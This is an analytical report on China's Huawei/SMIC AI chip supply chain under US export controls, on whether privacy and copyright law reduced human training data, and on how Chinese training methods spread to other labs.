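where D is the number of defects per square millimetre. Epoch AI assumes, as an illustration, that 70 percent of phone chips of 137 square millimetres work. With the same D, about 18 percent of 665-square-millimetre dies would work and about 35 percent of 400-square-millimetre ones. SMIC would then get roughly twice as much working silicon from each wafer by making the smaller die.

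SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors on a square millimetre. The TSMC process for Nvidia's new Rubin chips fits 224 million. The difference comes largely from lithography machines, which print chip patterns onto silicon. Export rules keep the most advanced ones, which use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, out of China. SMIC uses older machines and prints fine patterns in several passes, which is slower and more expensive. Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep its twofold advantage through 2030.

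The resulting chip works, but it is slow. With 8-bit numbers, the Ascend 950 is about half as fast as Nvidia's H100 from 2022. With 4-bit numbers, Nvidia's B300 is almost seven times as fast as the 950. Huawei's chip compares better per dollar. Epoch AI assumes that the 950DT, the version with faster memory, costs $20,000 and the B300 costs $40,000. At those prices, Nvidia's chip does 3.4 times as many calculations per dollar, and the two chips can move the same amount of data to and from memory per dollar.

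Huawei also got around the 2020 rule. In 2024 it bought about $500 million of 7-nanometre wafers from TSMC through another company, Sophgo. Someone who took apart a 910C found dies from TSMC and memory from the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix. The 800,000 Ascends that Huawei made in 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate, are therefore poor evidence of what Chinese factories can make.

### Stacking layers instead of shrinking transistors

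Huawei's most ambitious answer to SMIC's limits is LogicFolding, which stacks one layer of logic on top of another. Huawei started with a 2026 phone chip and reports that folding raised transistor density by 54 percent and cut power use by 41 percent. By 2031 it wants to match the density of a 1.4-nanometre process using 5-nanometre-class transistors.

Folding an accelerator is much harder than folding a phone chip. An Ascend gives off hundreds of watts of heat, compared with perhaps ten for a phone chip. Both dies in a stack also have to work, and larger dies are more likely to have defects. By Epoch AI's figures, even if the bonding never failed, about half of all stacks would work with phone-sized dies but only about 1 percent with dies of 800 square millimetres. Huawei plans its first folded Ascend for 2030.

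LogicFolding is probably the best example of the controls redirecting Huawei's research. China can't import EUV machines, but it can still import most of the machines that bond one layer to another, so stacking is one of the few ways left to make chips denser. Nvidia also reportedly plans to ship accelerators with stacked logic in 2028, on a much denser process. Engineers who never faced the controls had reasons to stack chips too, so the world would probably have got the technique without the controls.

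### Memory for 1.5 million chips

An accelerator spends much of its time waiting for data, so it needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory chips placed right beside the processor. Epoch AI considers HBM the main limit on Huawei's production. Chinese companies bought about 13 million stacks in late 2024, before US controls on HBM took effect. Huawei's 910C accelerator needs eight stacks, so this was enough for about 1.6 million of them, minus those that failed during assembly. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026.

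Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascends in 2026 and divides them by type of memory. The last column below gives their H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same theoretical speed. A 950 counts as 0.5 of an H100 and a 910C as 0.76.

| Chip | Number | Memory | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 750,000 | Slower non-HBM memory, probably Chinese | 380,000 |
| 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled foreign HBM | 330,000 |
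| 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM | 120,000 |
| 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM | 40,000 |

Half of the chips use no HBM. The 950PR probably uses something close to the memory in phones, and moves data half as fast as the 910C. When a model answers a question, it first reads the prompt, which takes a lot of calculation, and then writes the answer token by token, which takes a lot of memory traffic. Huawei designed the 950PR for the first step and the 950DT for the second. Splitting the work this way is a sensible way to save scarce HBM, but it is also useful to companies with plenty of chips. Epoch AI suspects that American labs already do something similar.

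The estimate for Chinese HBM may be too high. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported in late November that no Chinese maker was yet producing HBM in volume and that Huawei had not named its HBM supplier. If so, many of the 240,000 chips in the third row either contain foreign memory or will arrive late. Huawei also plans to present an HBM design with twice as many data pins per unit area as the chips Samsung and SK Hynix now mass-produce (*Huawei plans to unveil HBM design to challenge Samsung and SK hynix*, TechNode, 2026), but a factory still has to make it.

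Buyers are already paying more because of the shortage. The Russian news site CNews reported in September 2026 that Chinese makers had raised the prices of new AI chips by up to 50 percent as memory became more expensive worldwide.

### Machines for chip factories

Before the controls tightened, Chinese companies supplied only 10 to 15 percent of the chipmaking equipment China bought. Their share rose from 25 percent in 2024 to 35 percent in 2025, according to CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*. Their share of machines that etch silicon or coat it with thin films has reached 40 percent. CSIS thinks much of this equipment makes older kinds of chips. The toolmaker Naura, for example, reportedly supplies 60 percent of one type of furnace on SMIC's 28-nanometre lines.

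Lithography is the weakest part of China's chip supply chain. Scientists in Shenzhen have reportedly built an EUV machine, partly from used parts made by the Dutch company ASML, but Epoch AI does not expect Chinese EUV machines to matter before 2030. Until then, SMIC needs the older foreign machines it already has, spare parts for them, and any more machines it can buy.

### Connecting many weak chips

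Huawei does best at building large systems. Its CloudMatrix 384 connects 384 Ascend 910C chips, while Nvidia's comparable system connects 72 Blackwell chips. The research firm SemiAnalysis calculates that each Ascend is about a third as fast as a Blackwell. With more than five times as many chips, the Huawei system is almost twice as fast on paper, but it needs far more cables and electricity.

Huawei also planned to ship a system with up to 8,192 chips at the end of 2026. In Nvidia's system, all 72 chips can communicate at full speed at the same time. Huawei can't do this with thousands of chips, so it puts 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a pod and 8 pods in the full system. Data moving between pods shares its route with a lot of other traffic.

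Such a system suits mixture-of-experts models like DeepSeek's, because engineers can spread the experts over many chips, leaving each with less to store and calculate. Its speed depends on how well the software keeps traffic local, and Huawei hasn't published the measurements outsiders would need to judge it. Google already connects 9,216 of its own accelerators in a different layout, so companies build very large systems even without a chip shortage.

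### Software and the problem of training

Nvidia's CUDA software has a long lead over Huawei's CANN. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but couldn't finish a training run, even after Huawei sent engineers, and went back to Nvidia's chips. Another Epoch AI article describes Chinese chip software in general as bug-prone and poorly documented.

Running a finished model is easier than training one. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs in Inner Mongolia to run models, and has no plans to train on them (TechNode, 2026, citing Bloomberg). Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make twice that many 950DTs in 2026. Some developers do train on Chinese chips. The delivery company Meituan claims to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 of them, a claim that Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines.

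The controls may help Huawei most with software. CUDA, Nvidia's software, improved because leading AI labs kept reporting its faults. Chinese labs that can't get enough Nvidia chips have a reason to do the same for Huawei, which they would hardly bother to do otherwise. Huawei has also published much of the code for CANN, its counterpart to CUDA, so that outside programmers can improve it. Epoch AI thinks this could narrow the gap with Nvidia faster than the chips' specifications suggest, but Chinese labs still choose Nvidia when they can.

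### Output, data centres and sales

Nvidia will make about 5.9 million AI chips in 2026, almost four times as many as Huawei, and Nvidia's chips are much faster. Epoch AI puts Nvidia's output at 23 million H100-equivalents and Huawei's at 880,000, which is less than 4 percent of Nvidia's. At the top of Epoch's uncertainty range, the figure is only 6 percent. The gap in useful work is probably wider, since Huawei's weaker software leaves more of its chips' speed unused. If Huawei had no smuggled or stockpiled high-bandwidth memory and couldn't use the slower memory in its 950PR chip, its output could stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028.

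Satellite images give a partly independent check. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated how much heat the cooling equipment at one of China's largest AI data centres could remove, and from that how much power its computers could use. They then used estimates of Huawei's sales to infer that the site probably held about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs. Those chips would provide 81,000 H100-equivalents of compute, with a range of 36,000 to 141,000. This is 7 percent of the compute at SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world.

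Horinger may not be the largest data centre in China. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) estimates that another in Inner Mongolia, which TikTok's owner ByteDance may use, has 123,000 H100-equivalents. Like Horinger, it seems to run on 910Cs. So even the data centres that rely on Huawei's chips probably contain many dies from Taiwan and much memory from South Korea.

Huawei's position looks much stronger in figures for the Chinese market. The research firm TrendForce projects that Chinese companies will supply half of China's AI chips in 2026, according to CSIS. But that share can rise simply because fewer foreign chips are available. Chinese companies also use a lot of compute outside China. ServerNews, citing the South China Morning Post, estimates that their access to foreign cloud computing in 2026 is equivalent to a million H100s, more than Huawei's whole output for the year.

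Fox News' *China's routing of Biden in chip war with US* (2026) puts Huawei's expected chip revenue for 2026 at $12 billion. Divided among 1.5 million Ascend chips, that would be $8,000 each, far below the $20,000 that Epoch AI assumes for a 950DT. Huawei may keep many of the chips for its own data centres instead of selling them, or one of the estimates may be wrong.

### What happened to trade

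Chinese chipmakers were able to expand partly because they bought more machines from countries other than the United States. *Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026) measured this for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. It used monthly data from January 2017 to August 2024 on exports of 32 types of chip-related goods from the United States, the EU and five Asian economies. It compared exports of controlled goods to China with exports of other goods and exports to other destinations, before and after four rounds of US rules between 2020 and 2023.

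The controls reduced American chip exports to China by 21 percent. American exports of chipmaking equipment did not change significantly, while other countries' equipment exports to China rose by 66.2 percent, or about $11.45 billion a year. The increase was 139 percent for the EU and 65 percent for Japan. But Taiwan's exports of both chips and equipment fell, which Bonnet and colleagues attribute to its close ties with the American chip industry.

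The 21 percent figure probably understates how far the controls cut China off from AI chips. Customs categories combine advanced chips with ordinary ones, which the United States never restricted. And because TSMC makes Nvidia's chips in Taiwan, many of them don't count as American exports.

The equipment figure is harder to interpret. Bonnet and colleagues adjust for changes in total trade between two countries and in each exporter's worldwide sales of a product. These adjustments don't remove the effect of an investment boom limited to Chinese chip factories, and the Chinese government was funding such a boom at the time. Chinese firms may also have bought machines early because they expected Japan and the Netherlands to introduce controls, as both did in 2023. The increase began about eight months after a new rule and persisted, so a few weeks of panic buying can't explain it.

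If the estimate is roughly right, the second supply chain is partly European and Japanese. American rules moved some demand for equipment from American companies to their competitors, and Chinese factories still got all but the most advanced machines.

### Would China have built it anyway?

China's government began its largest programme of chip subsidies in 2014 and 2015, years before the first sanctions on Huawei. CSIS estimates that about $150 billion of public money has gone into it. The government wanted domestic companies to supply 70 percent of China's chips by 2025, but they supplied only about 30 percent. Chinese buyers preferred foreign chips because they were generally better.

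CSIS argues that the controls gave companies a reason of their own to buy from Chinese suppliers, which subsidies could not do, because companies now feared that Washington might cut them off. Dan Wang had predicted this in 2021. The equipment figures fit this argument well. Despite the subsidies, the domestic share stayed low until 2021, then more than doubled after the controls.

Changes that coincided with the controls weren't necessarily caused by them, though. CSIS also links the controls to a 9.8 percent fall in China's chip output in 2022, but the broad controls only began that October, so they can't explain much of the full-year fall. Bonnet and colleagues found that Chinese production capacity grew over the period they studied, and think long-planned industrial policy probably supported that growth.

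Some of the demand for Chinese chips now comes from Beijing's decisions rather than Washington's. In 2024 the Chinese government reportedly told telecom companies to remove all foreign chips from their networks by 2027. After the United States began to allow sales of Nvidia's H200, Chinese officials encouraged companies to avoid it "unless absolutely necessary". The controls probably made Beijing more determined to become self-reliant, but it had that goal long before they were imposed.

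The controls seem to have affected parts of the supply chain differently. Huawei was already designing accelerators, and SMIC and CXMT already existed. The controls mainly added customers, whose feedback Huawei needs to improve its software. Public grants to Huawei also grew, according to Fox News. But the controls made the chips worse by keeping EUV machines from SMIC and good memory from Huawei.

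So far the losses in quality and volume look larger than the gains. Huawei lost access to TSMC, the best foundry in the world, in 2020. With TSMC's current processes and Korean memory, it could almost certainly make faster Ascend chips today, though it might sell fewer of them in China, where they would compete with Nvidia's best.

### Does it add to the world's compute?

The second supply chain could speed up AI worldwide even if its chips are poor, as long as they add to what Nvidia makes. When Nvidia can't make enough chips to meet demand, it can sell the chips it can't sell to China to other buyers. It then makes as many as before, and every Huawei accelerator adds to the world's supply.

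Nvidia seems short of supply in 2026. It has the world's largest allocation of HBM, yet Epoch AI reports that it is reducing the memory in next year's best chip because memory is scarce and expensive. When supply is short, the controls mostly change who gets Nvidia's chips. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) considers what would happen if the United States let Nvidia sell three million H200s to China in a year. Each is about as fast as an H100, so if Nvidia's total output stayed at 23 million H100-equivalents, customers elsewhere would have 20 million. Blocking the sales would give those customers 15 percent more, and many of them are leading American labs. Controls could therefore advance the frontier a little without causing any innovation.

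Not all of Huawei's output is extra, however, because smuggled HBM would otherwise have gone to another buyer. Some of the stockpiled HBM would probably also have ended up in accelerators elsewhere, though other chipmakers might have had less use for it because it is an older type. If we count only Ascends with Chinese memory, the table above gives about 500,000 H100-equivalents, or 2 percent of Nvidia's output.

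The world also loses compute if Nvidia can't replace all its Chinese sales. Let u be the share of those sales that Nvidia neither makes up elsewhere nor produces for. With three million H200s refused, the change in the world's compute is

500,000 − u × 3,000,000.

This is positive only if u is less than one sixth. If Huawei would have made half of the 500,000 anyway, u has to be less than one twelfth. On these illustrative numbers, the second supply chain can make up for only a modest loss of production at Nvidia.

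In a year of severe shortage, u may be close to zero. It was higher in 2025, when new licence rules left Nvidia with H20 chips designed for China that few others wanted. Over several years u may rise again, because TSMC and the memory makers may build fewer factories if they expect to sell less to China. Strong demand elsewhere could make up for this, and the Korean and American memory makers plan to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on factories by 2030.

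Controls on equipment reduce the world's compute more directly. SMIC and CXMT would make more and better chips if they could buy any machine they wanted, and those chips would also add to the world's supply. An EUV machine refused to SMIC may go to TSMC instead, but only if ASML is short of machines and TSMC has room for it. Together, the controls could therefore leave the world with less compute, even if the ban on selling chips alone leaves it with slightly more.

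The balance could change as Chinese memory production grows. In an optimistic Epoch AI scenario for 2030, Huawei produces 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents, more than half of Nvidia's 2026 output. How much of Huawei's output could be credited to the controls would depend on how fast China would have expanded production without them.

### Ascends outside China

Most Ascends appear to stay in China, where customers want more than Huawei can make. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced that her country would install 3,000 Ascends, but her office withdrew the statement within a day, and Huawei said it had sold none there. The US government had warned that month that using Ascends might break American export rules, which gave foreign buyers a reason to hesitate.

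Former US official Keith Krach warns that Huawei's expansion abroad is helping Beijing narrow America's lead in AI (Compton, 2026, *China narrows America's AI lead as Huawei expands its global tech footprint*). Huawei sells phones and network equipment in many countries, and Villasenor expects its relationships there to help it sell data-centre chips too. But a country with Huawei's network equipment does not necessarily have its accelerators. American Affairs points out that outsiders find it increasingly hard to follow what Chinese chip companies are doing because the subject has become politically sensitive.

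People abroad can use Huawei's Ascend chips without importing them. Chinese chips have started to run popular models, according to Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape*. Someone in Brazil or Kenya who sends a question to DeepSeek may get an answer from a data centre in Inner Mongolia. For now, this is probably a more important way for Huawei's compute to reach the rest of the world than chip exports.

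## Have privacy and copyright limits led to training with less data from people?

Privacy and copyright limits have changed how some companies use data, but there is little sign that they made the leading AI labs train on less human text. European companies stored about a quarter less data after the EU's privacy law took effect, and inventors there moved towards AI methods that need less data. The labs that build language models have also found ways to train on less human text, but this seems to be mainly because good text is running out. Most of these methods use more compute.

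### What laws and websites restrict

The EU passed its main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in April 2016 and began to enforce it in May 2018. It covers any information about an identifiable person, including email and IP addresses, and applies to companies outside the EU that serve people inside it. A company needs a legal basis, such as consent, to use personal data, and people can ask it to correct or delete their data. Fines can reach 4 percent of worldwide revenue or €20 million, whichever is larger. AI developers can delete a record from a training set but can't easily remove its influence from a model already trained on it.

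Copyright law affects training because developers copy texts when they collect them. Since 2019, EU law has allowed such copying for data analysis unless the owner objects. In the United States, courts decide case by case whether such copying counts as "fair use". The New York Times sued OpenAI over the use of its articles in December 2023. In June 2025, a federal judge in California ruled that Anthropic could train on books it had bought, but had no right to build a library of pirated ones. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books. The ruling and the settlement give labs a reason to buy books rather than train on fewer of them.

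Website owners can also refuse to have their text collected. Many use a file called robots.txt to list the pages that crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, should leave alone. In 2024 the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of volunteer researchers, studied the sites behind C4, a widely used collection of web text. Within a year, owners had closed off about 5 percent of all the text, and more than 28 percent of the text from the most important and best-maintained sites. But crawlers can ignore the file, so these refusals limit only the developers who respect them.

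### European firms stored less data and used less compute

*Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) compares firms that operate only in the EU with similar American firms in the same industries, using a global cloud-computing provider's records from 2015 to 2021. Two years after the GDPR took effect, the European firms stored 25.7 percent less data relative to the American ones and used 15.4 percent less computation. That is about 12 percent less data per unit of computation. The results were similar without firms that used several cloud providers, so the European firms had probably not just moved their data elsewhere.

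Demirer and colleagues estimate that the elasticity of substitution between data and computation, σ, ranges from 0.32 in manufacturing to 0.44 in software. If data becomes p times as expensive relative to computation, a firm that minimises its costs multiplies its ratio of data to computation by

p^(−σ).

The GDPR raised the cost of data for software firms by an estimated 28.1 percent. With an elasticity of substitution between data and computation (σ) of 0.44, that increase leads a firm to use about 10 percent less data per unit of computation (1.281^(−0.44) ≈ 0.90). Because σ is well below 1, data and computation work best together, so a firm that loses data has less use for computers. These firms did not buy extra compute to make up for missing data.

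The law also gave them only a weak reason to invent something better. Data became 22.4 percent more expensive for the average firm, but it made up only 23 percent of firms' combined spending on data and computation. Total production costs rose by 0.08 percent in manufacturing and 0.62 percent in software. By Binswanger's reasoning, a firm does little research on how to use less of an input that accounts for such a small share of its costs.

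These results apply more to ordinary businesses than to AI labs. Most of the firms kept business records rather than training sets, and Demirer and colleagues excluded multinationals, which include the largest AI developers. They also found smaller cost increases at larger firms and at those that relied more on computation, so the law may have affected a leading lab even less.

### The apps that disappeared

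A privacy law can also stop products from being made. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Janßen, Kesler and colleagues followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019. When GDPR took effect, over a third of the available apps left the store, and the rate of new apps entering fell by 47.2 percent. The number of new apps that reached 10,000 installations within a year fell nearly as much, so consumers lost successful products as well as ones that few people wanted. The researchers estimate that the lower rate of entry would eventually reduce the benefit consumers get from apps by about a third.

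The GDPR applies to any app with users in the EU, so researchers had no clearly unaffected apps to use for comparison. A reply from the University of Oxford (2022) argues that Google caused most of the fall in app numbers by removing outdated and low-quality apps from its store. Google's store lost 116,654 apps on a single day more than a month before the law took effect. Apple's store had no similar drop, although its developers had to obey the same law.

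This objection is strong against the figure for apps that left but weaker against the fall in new apps, although Google had also become stricter about which apps it let in. A survey of 650 German developers by Janßen and colleagues gives more direct evidence. One in seven had removed an app because of the law's requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. The GDPR therefore reduced the number of apps available to consumers, but probably by far less than a third.

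### Patents for saving data and protecting privacy

If the law made data scarce, inventors should have looked for ways to use less of it. *Data-Biased Innovation* (Frey, Presidente and Andres, 2024) sorted AI patent applications from 57 countries between 2010 and 2021 by how much data the methods need. After the GDPR, applicants that sold more to the EU filed more data-saving patents and fewer data-intensive ones. Most of the shift came from applicants based in the EU. According to *How Has GDPR Affected AI Innovation?*, a blog post about the study, their data-saving patents rose by 1.6 percentage points after 2018 and their data-intensive ones fell by 1.5 points.

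The GDPR seems to have moved some European inventors toward data-saving AI methods, while inventors worldwide shifted from those methods to data-intensive ones during the 2010s. The change in Europe is small and doesn't seem to have made inventors more productive. Frey and colleagues report that AI patenting in the EU appears to have fallen overall.

*Privacy regulation and firm performance* (Frey and Presidente, 2024) found a similar pattern outside the EU. The study covered 276,638 firms in 31 countries and measured how much each firm's industry sold to European consumers or bought from European technology companies. Firms in industries that bought more from Europe spent more on research and filed more privacy patents, such as one for software that manages users' consent, but their total number of patents did not change significantly. Technology firms that sold to European consumers lost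 2.1 percent of their profits.

This fits only the weak version of Porter's hypothesis. Frey and Presidente don't claim to show that the law caused the changes, and they expect the new privacy patents to be a one-off. A consent manager helps a company obey the law but doesn't help an AI model learn more from less data.

Estimates of the effect on AI invention overall vary. Yoon, Belkhouja and Dau (2025), in *Privacy protection laws, national culture, and artificial intelligence innovation around the world*, compared 48 countries from 2000 to 2019 and found that those under the GDPR produced 10.8 percent fewer AI patents a year relative to the others. They count the law's effect from 2011, when the EU announced its plans, seven years before anyone had to comply. The result also held with starting dates of 2016 and 2018. However, the comparison countries include the United States and China,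 whose AI industries grew quickly in those years for many reasons besides the absence of the GDPR. A bachelor's thesis by Rydfors (2025) found no significant effect on AI patenting or on the share of data-saving methods.

Patents may also miss a change in how ambitious firms are. *The Impact of the EU General Data Protection Regulation on Innovation* (Blind, Niebel and Rammer, 2022) followed the same firms over several years. After the GDPR, these firms introduced more incremental innovations and fewer radical ones, according to ZEW Mannheim's summary of the research, *How Stricter Data Protection Regulations Impact Innovation in Firms*.

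### Text written by models

Synthetic data is text that a model writes for itself or another model to learn from. A model can rewrite existing text, which gives the model being trained several chances to learn the same facts without seeing the same sentences. Moonshot tested this for its K2 model in 2025. An early version of the model answered 24 percent of a set of factual questions correctly after training on the original text ten times, and 29 percent after training once on each of ten rewritten versions.

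The drawback is the extra compute needed to write the text. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, and writing a token takes about two. If a model of the same size rewrites all the text and the new model trains on it once, total compute rises by a third. If the rewriting model has ten times as many parameters as the new one, total compute more than quadruples.

Rewriting also doesn't remove the need for human authors. The facts still come from their texts, which the developer has to copy first. A lab that rewrites texts to avoid copyright claims may therefore still face them.

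Synthetic data can go further beyond its human sources in mathematics and programming. A model writes many solutions to a problem, a computer checks the answers, and the lab trains the model to favour the methods that worked. DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, learned much of its reasoning this way. Labs would probably generate these solutions even if they could use every book for free, because people rarely write down every step and mistake on the way to an answer.

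### Training on the same text many times

The simplest way to get more from a limited amount of text is to train on it more than once. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) cites earlier research which found that up to four passes over the same text worked almost as well as new text, but the gains from further passes shrank quickly. With too many passes, the model overfits, meaning it learns peculiarities of its training text and gets worse at predicting other text.

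Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, asked how good a model could become with only 200 million tokens and as much compute as it could use. They delayed overfitting with weight decay, which keeps pulling the model's parameters towards zero so that it relies less on rare details. The best setting for their larger models was about thirty times the usual one. With it, the prediction error on new text, or loss, followed

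loss = 0.05/N^1.02 + 3.43,

where N is the number of parameters in billions. A model with 300 million parameters has a loss of about 3.60 and one with 1.4 billion about 3.47. No model can get below 3.43 this way, however large it is.

Kim and colleagues got below that limit by training several models separately and averaging their predictions, a method called ensembling. Each model learns somewhat different things from the same text. They estimate that the loss would fall to 3.27 with very many models of 300 million parameters each. Combining ensembles with larger models would take 5.17 times less data to match the best result of ordinary training.

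That saving takes a lot of compute. Eight models that each go through the text 16 times use 128 times as much as one model that goes through it once. Running the ensemble would also take a lot of compute, but Kim and colleagues trained a single small model to imitate eight and kept 83 percent of the benefit. *q0* (2026) reduces the compute needed for training by combining snapshots from one long run instead of training each model separately.

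Min (2026) raised the number of useful passes further in *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*. Min trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on one billion tokens and varied the batch size, the amount of text the model processes before each adjustment of its parameters. Small batches make the adjustments less regular, which seems to prevent overfitting. Min also divided the documents into new sequences for every pass and changed how the model stores its vocabulary.

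| Method | Best number of passes | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Batches of 512 sequences | 8 | 3.124 |
| Batches of 64 sequences | 20 | 2.977 |
| Batches of 64 sequences with Min's other changes | 32 | 2.946 |

The last method uses four times as much compute as the first. It also takes much longer, because batches run one after another and smaller batches leave less work to divide among chips. Min estimates that a model with 70 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of text could need more than 20 years of training to get close to its best result. No lab would wait that long, so a large model would get only part of the gain that Min measured in small ones.

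### Licensed and public-domain text

A developer can avoid most copyright disputes by training only on text that is out of copyright or that its owners have released for anyone to use. In June 2025 researchers led by the non-profit lab EleutherAI published the Common Pile, eight terabytes of such text, including old books, government documents and computer code. They trained two models on it, each with seven billion parameters. The models did about as well as the first two Llama models of the same size, which Meta had trained with similar amounts of compute on data that included unlicensed text.

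So the text was not much worse, but there was much less of it. The larger of the two training runs used two trillion tokens, whereas Alibaba trained Qwen3, also released in 2025, on 36 trillion. The Qwen3 model of similar size did considerably better. A lab could narrow the gap by buying licences from publishers, but a rich lab can afford them more easily than a small one.

### Training that limits what a model can reveal

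Differential privacy lets a developer use personal data while limiting what the finished model can reveal about any one record. Suppose D and D′ are two training sets that are identical except for one record. The training method is differentially private if, for every set S of possible models,

P(the model from D is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(the model from D′ is in S) + δ.

A small ε means including a given record makes little difference to the result. If ε is 2, including the record can make an outcome at most about 7.4 times as likely, apart from a tiny allowance δ. Developers achieve this by limiting how far any single record can change the model in one training step and then adding random noise.

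The noise makes the model worse. *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* (2025) warns that settings strong enough to give meaningful privacy can lower accuracy by ten percentage points or more. In September 2025, Google released VaultGemma, a language model with one billion parameters that it trained from the start with ε at 2, treating each passage of 1,024 tokens as a record. By Google's own comparison, VaultGemma performs about as well as ordinary models from five years earlier.

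Private training also needs very large batches to average out the noise, but Min found that training repeatedly on the same text works best with small ones. A lab that wanted to do both would therefore have to give up some of the benefit of one or the other.

### Is the law the reason?

The amount of training text grew quickly after the GDPR took effect in 2018. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on about 300 billion tokens in 2020, and DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion in 2024, nearly fifty times as many. If privacy law had made text scarce, training sets would probably have grown more slowly, or labs would have turned to data-saving methods soon after the law took effect. The recent work on those methods came years later, when developers had already used much of the public web.

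The researchers themselves also point to this shortage. Kim and colleagues write that compute for pretraining grows fourfold a year while web text grows by 3 percent. *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (2026) likewise says that natural sources of data are running out. Neither Kim and colleagues nor Min mentions privacy or copyright when introducing the work. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that labs would be using all public human text sometime between 2026 and 2032.

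Legal limits can still bring that point forward, and a rough calculation suggests by how much. A common rule for dividing compute is to increase a model's size and its training text in proportion. Both then grow with the square root of compute, so if compute quadruples every year, labs need twice as much text every year. If restrictions removed a share r of all usable text, the shortage would arrive earlier by

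log₂(1/(1 − r)) years.

Removing 5 percent of the text brings it forward by about a month. Removing 28 percent, the share that would be lost if the whole web had closed as fast as C4's most important sites, brings it forward by about six months. Removing half would bring it forward by only a year. The restrictions may matter more than this suggests, because they fall heavily on books and news, which are worth more to a lab than an average web page.

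This work is also being done outside Europe, which is some further evidence against the GDPR as the cause. Moonshot and DeepSeek are in China, Kim and colleagues are at Stanford, and Min works at Berkeley and the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle. American applicants also file more data-saving AI patents than European ones, according to the same blog post on Frey and colleagues' work. But the GDPR can apply to American companies too, and they face most of the large copyright suits, so location doesn't rule out a legal motive.

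Copyright and privacy law clearly led to licensed and private training. Developers with no concern for copyright or privacy would have little reason to accept the worse models that result from a smaller library or added noise. Licensed and private training are like the inventions that Hicks thought worth adopting only after prices changed. Labs would probably have developed repeated training and synthetic data anyway, which are useful even without such limits.

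### More chips to make up for less text

Most of these substitutes use more compute to reach the same quality. A limit on data therefore works like a fall in algorithmic efficiency, and its effect on demand for chips depends on how quickly the benefits of extra capability diminish. A lab that must match a rival's model will buy more chips to make up for the missing text, but a company with less to gain may settle for a worse model and buy fewer, as European firms did after the GDPR.

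Limits on data are harder on a lab that is also short of chips. An American lab has enough compute to train on the same text dozens of times or to generate billions of rewritten pages, but a Chinese lab under export controls has to take that compute from its other work. The Chinese lab may do better to collect more human text, if China's laws and courts allow it.

Labs usually add chips to finish training sooner, but when text is scarce and repeated, this can also make the model worse. Min found that, even with the same deadline, a small batch on fewer chips could give a better model than a large batch on more chips.

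## Do the resulting methods reach the leading labs and the rest of the world?

Developers in the United States, France and South Korea have adopted training methods that Chinese labs published, and most say so in their own technical reports. It is much harder to tell whether the leading American labs have done the same, because they no longer publish how they build their best models. This matters because a published method can advance the most capable models only if the leading labs did not already have it.

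### Adoption by open developers

Open developers let anyone download their models' parameters, and many also explain how they trained the models. DeepSeek's design for mixture-of-experts models has spread widely among these developers. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes an American model with 400 billion parameters. Its expert layers follow DeepSeek's, but with larger experts to make the model run faster.

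The closest copy of DeepSeek's V3 is Large 3, which the French company Mistral AI released in December 2025. Sebastian Raschka, who compares the designs of open models, found that the two have the same architecture, except that Large 3's experts are twice as large and half as numerous. Mistral probably trained the model from scratch, since it has its own tokenizer. The company used Nvidia's Hopper chips, so, like the South Korean developers of A.X K2, it chose DeepSeek's design without having to work around a chip embargo.

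Nvidia uses several methods developed in China. In *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), the router balances work among experts with the adjustable scores that DeepSeek used in V3, plus a small version of the older penalty. Nvidia trained *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) partly with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that DeepSeek introduced in 2024. With this method, the model writes several answers to each question, sixteen in Nvidia's case, and learns from how each answer's score compares with the group's average.

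| Method | Chinese lab | Adopter | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert design | DeepSeek | Arcee (US), Mistral (France) | Sirovatka and colleagues; Raschka |
| Balancing experts with adjustable scores | DeepSeek | Nvidia (US), Arcee's smaller models | Nvidia; Sirovatka and colleagues |
| Latent attention | DeepSeek | Mistral | Raschka |
| Kimi Delta Attention | Moonshot | Upstage (South Korea) | Upstage's *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) |
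| GRPO | DeepSeek | Nvidia | Nvidia |
| Muon optimiser at very large scale | Moonshot | Arcee | Raschka; Sirovatka and colleagues |

The last row shows how hard it is to assign credit. An optimiser is the rule for adjusting a model's parameters after each training step. Keller Jordan and others introduced the Muon optimiser in 2024, and Sirovatka and colleagues credit them, not Moonshot. But Moonshot showed in 2025 that Muon works for a model with a trillion parameters, so later users didn't have to risk an expensive training run to find out.

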